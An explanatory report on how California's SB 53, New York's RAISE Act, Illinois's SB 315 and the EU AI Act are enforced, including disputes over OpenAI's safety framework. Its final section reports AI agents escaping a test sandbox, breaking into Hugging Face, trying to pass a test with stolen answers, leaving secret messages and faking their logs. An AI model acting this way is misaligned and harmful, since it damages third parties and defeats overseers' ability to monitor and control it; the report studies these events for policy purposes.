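# Enforcing disclosure-only frontier AI laws: what regulators can do under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU rules

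## What do these laws require, and of whom?

A disclosure-only AI law requires the developer of a very capable AI model to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents, but does not require official approval before the developer trains or releases the model. Three American states have such a law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). All three states worked from the same template, according to the law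 firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Unlike licensing laws, these laws don't require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Suppose a developer promises in its safety plan to test how much each new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Under a licensing law, the developer would send the test results to an agency and wait for an answer, as a drug company does with its trial results. Under SB 53, it must publish a summary of the results no later than the day of release, but it can release the model whatever officials think of them. If the developer skipped the test, it has broken its own plan and the state can sue, but by then the model is probably in use.

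"Disclosure-only" is a slightly loose name, because the duty to keep to the plan covers what a developer does as well as what it publishes. The developer still chooses what the plan says. Most of these plans began as company practice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, and says that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary. California's legislators noted this voluntary practice in the opening findings of SB 53, complained that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient, and made the practice compulsory for the largest firms.

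### Whom SB 53 covers

Coverage depends on computing power and revenue. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so later work on a model can take it over the threshold. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

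The revenue threshold misses a company that has raised billions from investors but sells very little, however capable its models are. The compute threshold misses models that become highly capable with less compute. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models were then below the compute threshold, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. By outside estimates, only a few models were above that threshold in October 2025, but others were expected to cross it soon. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the Legislature every year on whether to change the definitions.

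The law also covers a narrow set of harms. Nearly every duty refers to "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share value. A chatbot that encourages one user to harm himself is also outside the definition.

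### What SB 53 requires

The safety framework comes first. SB 53 calls it a "frontier AI framework", and only large frontier developers have to write one, publish it on their websites and comply with it. It must describe the developer's approach to ten matters:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing for them;
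- applying mitigations, meaning safeguards, in the light of those tests;
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company;
- using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework itself;
- securing unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, against theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
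- governing all this internally so that it actually happens;
- managing the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The statute sets no minimum standard for any of the ten items. As Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, a company picks its own methods and must then follow them. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

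Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, along with a website and a way to contact the developer. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took under its framework. The report can be part of a longer document such as a system card, the technical description that developers already tend to publish with a model.

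Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to third parties, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation. A model that only the developer's own staff use therefore needs no transparency report. For such models, a large frontier developer must send the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it informs Cal OES in writing.

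California requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe the reporting duty as one for large developers, but that section of the law applies to "a frontier developer" and has no revenue condition. Cal OES may also designate a federal reporting rule as equivalent, which lets a developer meet its California duty by following the federal rule.

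The last duty is a ban on false statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are implementing and complying with their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

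Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 53 requires smaller frontier developers to publish basic transparency reports, report incidents and refrain from misleading the public, but its civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

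### How New York, Illinois and the European Union differ

New York and Illinois copied California's thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk. The frameworks and transparency reports required in New York and California cover the same subjects, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but New York's wording is a little stronger. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each matter, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. A vague framework might therefore be harder to defend in New York, though no court has decided this because the act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

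The two newer laws require incident reports much sooner, within 72 hours of the developer learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In New York, developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. That office can make rules and may consider further reporting and publication requirements, so developers' duties there could grow without a new statute. In Illinois, developers report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

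New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to register. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement must give the company's names, addresses, significant owners and contact persons, so officials will know which companies the law covers and whom to call. Registration differs from a licence because the statement need not contain anything about the safety of a model, and neither act empowers officials to refuse it on safety grounds.

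Illinois goes furthest of the three. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out the requirement that large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, this requirement and the duty to have a framework both take effect on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from developers' documents about themselves to independent verification. However, an unfavourable audit does not block a release.

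The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice that providers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they comply with it. The Code resembles the state laws in that signatories write a safety framework, apply it and report on their models. Departing from the Code carries no penalty of its own. The AI Act requires more than disclosure. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk" must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents, whether or not it has promised to do so in a framework. Like the states, the EU does not require approval before release. However, a provider with a weak plan may be violating the AI Act because the plan is weak, while a company that faithfully follows such a plan may well be complying with SB 53.

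The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and applies no revenue test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills, the AI Act and voluntary company frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that such disagreements over definitions and scope seem small but have often held up legislation.

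| Law | Who is covered | What they publish | What they report | Who enforces | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report for each new model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk (large developers). Both go to Cal OES | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
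| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, with the framework "in detail" | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries of internal-use risk (large developers). Both go to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; the office itself for failures to register | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | As in California, plus a summary and a redacted copy of the yearly audit report | Incidents within 72 hours, to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General; summaries of internal-use risk (large developers), to the agency | Attorney General; the agency for failures to register | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
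| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models; stricter duties for those with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Summary of training content; under the voluntary Code, summaries of the framework and model reports where needed | Serious incidents, to the AI Office; under the Code, also the framework and model reports | European Commission, through its AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |

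### The "trust but verify" reasoning

California adopted this design after a more demanding bill failed. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Critics had attacked it for creating new liability for harms caused by AI, requiring developers to build in a way to shut down their models, and making cloud companies check their customers' identities. Newsom then commissioned an expert report on frontier AI policy, and SB 53 is based on the report's principle of "trust but verify".

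Ziosi (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 10 November 2026, with Scott Singer as lead writer. Ziosi and her co-authors start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for solid evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the basis for it. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators can write better-informed rules later.

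The case for disclosure-only laws has some force. Nobody in 2025 could have written the correct test for every dangerous capability, and any tests fixed in a statute would have become outdated. A company can change its own framework within weeks. Published frameworks also let outsiders compare developers' promises, which was difficult when each company decided what to reveal.

SB 53 is weaker on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The text of the act largely supports this. Cal OES must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to inspect a developer or order a test, and legislators removed a requirement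 for outside audits before passing the bill. The Carnegie report itself calls the law a first step and recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Its contributors are also close to the subject. Singer was a lead writer of the earlier California report, and one member of the writing group has since joined Cal OES and another the AI developer Anthropic.

### The four parts of enforcement leverage

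The strength of verification matters because of what an authority can do with the result. Enforcement leverage is the ability to change a developer's conduct. It has four parts: detecting a breach, proving it, punishing it and stopping it. The example of the developer that skipped its biological-weapons test illustrates each part.

To detect the breach, someone in government has to learn that the test never took place. A transparency report that omits the test may raise suspicion, but a report with a false summary of results will not. In that case, the government may have to find out from an employee, an incident or, in Illinois, an auditor.

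Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, and he must prove in court that the company departed from its own framework or made a materially false statement that the good-faith exception does not excuse. A departure is fairly easy to prove if the framework firmly commits the company to running a particular test, but if it promises only "appropriate" testing, the company's lawyers have considerable room to argue that it complied.

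The punishment is a civil penalty, which in California is at most $1 million per violation. Its effect depends on the company's size and the chance of being caught, since a developer has little reason to fear even a heavy fine for a violation that nobody is likely to discover.

Stopping the breach would require ordering the developer to run the test, or to withdraw the model until it has done so. SB 53's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties, and the only injunctions the act mentions protect employees against retaliation. But the act leaves the remedies of other laws intact, so an Attorney General who wants a court to halt a release would have to look for that power in those laws.

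## When does a developer break a law that lets it write its own safety plan?

Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework (Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a copy of the penalty section). The Attorney General must prove the violation in a civil action and show that the company is a large frontier developer, which takes evidence about its computing power and revenue.

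### What the Attorney General would have to prove

A missing document is the easiest violation to prove. Developers must publish their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, so anyone can check whether and when they did. The summaries of internal-use risk go to Cal OES, which knows whether it has received them.

It is harder to judge whether a developer has broken the law when it has published a framework but the framework is inadequate. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) lists ten matters that a framework must describe, and a framework with nothing on the security of model weights would plainly not comply. A single sentence with little detail on the subject might be enough. A company defending such a framework would probably cite the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (*SB 53*, 2025), in which the committee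 wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures and that developers simply have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

To prove a false-statement violation, the Attorney General has to show that the developer said something false or misleading about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its framework. The falsehood must also be material, meaning important enough to matter. Even then, the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Legislators added this exemption late, to meet opponents' objections, and the act does not specify which side has to prove good faith.

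The best evidence would come from comparing the public statement with the company's internal papers. At OpenAI, for example, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders oversees the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In that framework, OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives, its decisions and its reasoning. If the Attorney General could obtain those papers, they would show what the company knew when it made a statement.

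For an unreported incident, the Attorney General has to prove that an event met one of the four statutory definitions, that the developer had discovered it, and that Cal OES received no report within 15 days. Cal OES's records would settle the last point. Three of the four definitions involve actual harm, which is usually difficult to hide. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Most of the evidence for that would be in the developer's logs, and engineers could disagree about how to interpret them.

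To prove that a developer failed to follow its framework, the Attorney General must show what the framework required at the time and that the developer did something else. The act does not require him to show that the developer intended the violation or that anyone was harmed, although the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity. The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so on the text alone, a company that honestly misread its framework could escape liability for saying that it had complied and still be liable for not having complied.

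### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over this last kind of violation began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Within days The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

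OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in this category. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because the model had passed all three of the company's indicator tests and OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the threshold.

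For such a model, OpenAI's framework requires the company to secure the model against theft, protect it against misuse before releasing it, help improve cyberdefence, and have safeguards against misalignment in place for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research. The Midas Project alleged that the misalignment safeguards were missing.

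OpenAI had in effect conceded much of the factual case. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it said that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report, its internal document explaining why its protections are sufficient. But OpenAI denied that it needed to satisfy one. In a note in the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

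The framework partly supports both readings. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the table entry for High cybersecurity, but in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI can argue that a safeguard is only needed where the risk it addresses exists. It can also point to a separate table, where a misalignment report is the "potential response" to a model that has long-range autonomy and is High in any category. That entry would be partly redundant if a High cybersecurity rating alone were enough.

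The critics' reading is still the more natural one. Elsewhere, the framework lists a model's lack of autonomous capability among the claims OpenAI can make to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that OpenAI had to make that argument in a Safeguards Report and could not use it to justify skipping the report.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the model's autonomy was open to dispute. The company admitted it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Its spokesperson told Nolan the model had shown no such capability in those tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

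The system card contains evidence for each side. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that its results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

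OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets", since a company can choose its own plan and change it when it needs to. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had not followed its plan. After reading the documents, he wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Both men had an interest in a strict reading of the law, but anyone can check their argument against the published text.

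No enforcement action is known to have followed. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It may have found no violation, decided that the wording made the case too risky, or not investigated at all. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but under consumer-protection and nuisance law.

The argument returned in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that the models had apparently worked independently for days. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had said it was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Johnston pointed out that OpenAI's February defence would no longer work, since a model that could do this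 clearly had long-range autonomy. For these models, an Attorney General might not need to resolve the ambiguity, but would still need to know what safeguards OpenAI had inside the company, which outsiders could not see.

### Why a vague promise is safer for the developer

A developer that skips a biological-weapons test is easy to sue if it promised that particular test but hard to sue if it promised only "appropriate" evaluations, even though its model is no safer in the second case. A lawyer concerned only with avoiding penalties would therefore advise a company to promise as little as the ten required topics allow, in terms it can interpret later.

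OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's own advisory group assesses whether they do, and its leadership makes the final decision. By the framework's own terms, the examples of safeguards in the appendix are not a definitive checklist. The firmest commitment is to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, but the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified safeguards and security standards for that level.

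It is also debatable whether the models that attacked Hugging Face crossed the Critical threshold. Several experts told Nolan in July that the models appeared to have done so. Johnston agreed, but noted that one route to the threshold requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and that it was unclear whether the flaws used in the attack were serious enough. The other route requires a novel attack strategy against a well-defended target, which would raise the question of what counts as novel. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models met the definition.

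OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so the act cannot have caused this vagueness. Companies had other reasons to be vague, since nobody could have known exactly which tests would suit the models of 2026. But the act creates a new legal risk in being precise, and the versions developers write now that it applies should show how strongly they respond to that risk.

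### How a developer can change its plan

A large frontier developer that makes a material modification to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not need anyone's permission, even if the change weakens the framework.

The act does not define "material modification", as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes. It also does not specify when the 30 days begin, though the natural reading is that they run from the change itself. On that reading, a developer could follow its new rules for up to 30 days before publishing them. The act does not require the justification to be a good one, but a company that gave materially false reasons for changing how it manages catastrophic risk could violate the ban on false statements.

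A developer's framework can also permit it to relax its safeguards, so that doing so counts as compliance. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements if a competitor releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. An Attorney General could check whether OpenAI had met the last two conditions, but would find it much harder to challenge the company's judgement about overall risk.

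Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, shows how much a developer can change its own safety plan. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. To the extent that the policy is part of Anthropic's SB 53 framework, the old pledge was fairly easy to enforce because the Attorney General would have had to prove only that safeguards were inadequate and that development continued. Under the new version, he would also have to prove that Anthropic had a significant lead. SB 53 would permit the change as long as Anthropic published the new text and its reasons in time.

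The case shows that SB 53 does little to hold a developer to a burdensome promise it wants to withdraw, because the promise binds only until the developer changes the text, and the developer decides when to do that. The case doesn't prove that SB 53 causes developers to retreat from their promises. Semafor's headline gives a commercial motive, the wish to avoid slowing down, which would exist without any law.

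On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a general tightening of its standards. Its new monitoring is some evidence of this, as it adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

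How much the rewrite helps enforcement will depend on which of these measures OpenAI commits to in its framework. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the new monitoring system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If OpenAI wrote into its framework that it "will" do this, an Attorney General could check the commitment against the company's logs. If the figure appears only in an announcement, the Attorney General could act only if the announcement was materially false or misleading. A company that expects to occasionally miss the target therefore has a reason to keep it out of the framework.

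Whether a developer has violated its own framework can depend on a single verb. In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it "expect[ed]" to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that its new model Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and the announcement still linked to the April 2025 update. Astra therefore seems to have crossed the threshold before OpenAI finished the new version. This might have been a violation if OpenAI had written that it "would" update the framework first, but it probably was not, because OpenAI wrote only that it expected to.

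### Whether minimum contents and public criticism are enough

Supporters of SB 53 can reply that a developer cannot escape the law by writing nothing, because a framework that omits any of the ten required subjects does not comply. New York's stricter wording may further reduce the room for vagueness once the RAISE Act takes effect. Ziosi and her co-authors count the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes early in implementing SB 53, so the present looseness may not be permanent.

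Publication also exposes a weak plan to criticism. The Midas Project could complain about GPT-5.3-Codex only because the framework and the system card were both public, and OpenAI had to defend its interpretation within a week of the release. Under SB 53, a company that deletes a safeguard from its plan must publish the change and its reasons, which may embarrass it in front of customers, employees and legislators.

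But criticism had also failed to get the wording fixed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong from about April 2025, said that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, that the role of long-range autonomy was unclear, and that the standard the safeguards had to meet was "super vague". About ten months later, OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. Outside readers had no means of making OpenAI correct it, and neither did the state. SB 53 does not empower an official to send a framework back for clearer drafting. The Attorney General's only option is to sue if he believes that the framework is too thin to comply at all.

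### What a court would have to settle

A judge in a case like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would first have to decide which document binds the company. In February Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding under California law, but in July she called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. OpenAI has also published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses terms from SB 53 such as "critical safety incidents". The Preparedness Framework concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Those thresholds are far above the ones in SB 53.

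OpenAI could therefore argue that the governance document is its statutory framework and that the Preparedness Framework is a separate company policy. The Attorney General could answer that SB 53 defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and that the Preparedness Framework fits this description. If companies can choose which document counts, they can keep their precise commitments in a voluntary policy and put only general ones in the document that the state can enforce. The same question arises over shorter explanations of company practice, such as OpenAI's overview of 18 November 2026, *Managing frontier AI risk*.

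The court would then have to choose how to read ambiguous words. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, which would favour the state, since the developer wrote the framework. They are more cautious about punishing someone under an unclear rule, which would favour the developer. A safety framework resembles both a contract and a penal rule, because it is a promise the company drafted and the state can penalize the company for breaking it. The contract approach would make vague wording riskier and give developers a reason to write clearly, while the penal approach would strengthen their incentive to be vague.

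A court would also have to decide how far to defer to the developer's own judgement. OpenAI's framework gives the Safety Advisory Group the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, and allows "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February the company relied on that group's view that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. If compliance means only that the right committee met and reached a conclusion, the state would have to prove that the company didn't follow its procedure. If the conclusion must also be reasonable, the court would need expert evidence on the model's abilities and would have to decide what a company may infer from substitute tests when no reliable test exists.

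Finally, a court would have to decide how much weight to give an explanation that the developer publishes after the framework itself. OpenAI published its note about the framework's "intended meaning" on the day it released the model, in the same system card that disclosed the gap in its monitoring. If the note clarified the framework, OpenAI did not need to follow the modification procedure. If the note changed the framework, OpenAI had 30 days to publish the modified version with a justification, and the state could argue that the old wording still governed any internal use before the change. If a court accepted such notes as proof of what a framework had always meant, a developer could disclose a breach and excuse it in the same document.

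## Did the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face have to be reported?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said that OpenAI did not have to report the attack under SB 53. The law covers four kinds of incident, and the attack clearly doesn't fit three of them. It might fit the fourth, and the best evidence that it does came out after the officials had answered.

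### When the attack happened and who knew

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, dating from 9 to 13 July (Dubach 2026, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack with its own testing. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

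The known damage was limited. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the agents reached internal infrastructure but accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected with the test they were taking. They also read some operational records of search queries.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature defined a critical safety incident as any one of these events:

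1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes a copy, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

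The attack does not fit the first category, because it was not a theft of model weights and nobody is known to have been hurt. The agents' escape looks very much like a loss of control, but under SB 53 a loss of control is reportable only if it kills or injures someone.

The attack resembles the kinds of conduct that the statute lists as catastrophic risks, which include unsupervised cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's control. But the statute also requires harm on the scale of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, and access to five datasets falls far short of that.

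Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, that reporting requirements should not depend on actual harm. If developers only have to report disasters, they say, the government will learn little that it and the public don't already know. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is hurt.

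### Whether the agents deceived OpenAI

Arnold and Llerena call it "far from clear" that the attack had to be reported, because each condition in the remaining category is open to dispute and the state would have to prove all of them.

The first condition is deception. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving the company. But they may only have been using every means available to complete the task. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

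On 26 August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research published more evidence in a 91-page analysis of the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Developers use such logs to monitor their models, so faking them looks like a deceptive technique for subverting that monitoring. SB 53 does not define deception, so OpenAI could still argue that it requires an intention to mislead and that nobody can show that a model has one.

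The deception must also occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. KQED reads this more broadly, as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But that evaluation measured hacking ability in a confined environment, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, OpenAI had not designed it to produce an attack on a real company. If OpenAI had been testing whether its agents would falsify logs, the falsification would be exempt, but a hacking test doesn't obviously exempt it. OpenAI's best reply is that testing a model's offensive hacking means inviting it to defeat any security it meets, including OpenAI's own.

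Arnold and Llerena think the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and an attack with little financial damage and no injuries is far from mass casualties. The condition can be met without any harm, though, because it concerns risk. The agents had just done two of the things the statute lists as routes to catastrophe. Several experts also thought in July that the models had crossed the Critical threshold in OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which is meant for more severe harms than SB 53 covers. SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, one of which is to alert the government when dangerous capabilities emerge.

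On balance, the case for a duty to report is respectable but uncertain. It was considerably weaker before the finding about the logs.

### What officials and legislators said

Before that finding was public, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the agency added that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Politico also reported that the attack fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

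Cal OES's view does not bind a court. SB 53 authorizes the agency to make regulations only about equivalent federal reporting rules, and the Attorney General sues for penalties. But an Attorney General who sued OpenAI for not reporting would have to explain why the agency that receives the reports had said publicly that none was due. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the attack, but the state's November suit against OpenAI relies on consumer-protection and nuisance law.

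Legislators' concerns at the August hearing went beyond this incident. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Her complaint was that, seven months after the law took effect, even the chair of the responsible committee could not tell whether developers were following it. She offered no evidence that any developer was breaking the law.

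Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the attack because it had "multiple state pathways" to trigger it, but did not say which would have applied. SB 1047 would have required more of companies than SB 53 does, including annual outside audits and, according to the law firm ZwillGen, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. No one can now establish whether those duties would have brought the escape to light sooner. Wiener also had reasons to defend his first bill, since he was running for Congress partly on his record on AI. In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong.

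Governor Newsom's office answered the criticism by saying that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve. However, the Department of Technology's yearly review covers only the definitions that determine which models and developers fall under the law. The Legislature can amend the definition of a critical safety incident, but SB 53 does not require anyone to review it.

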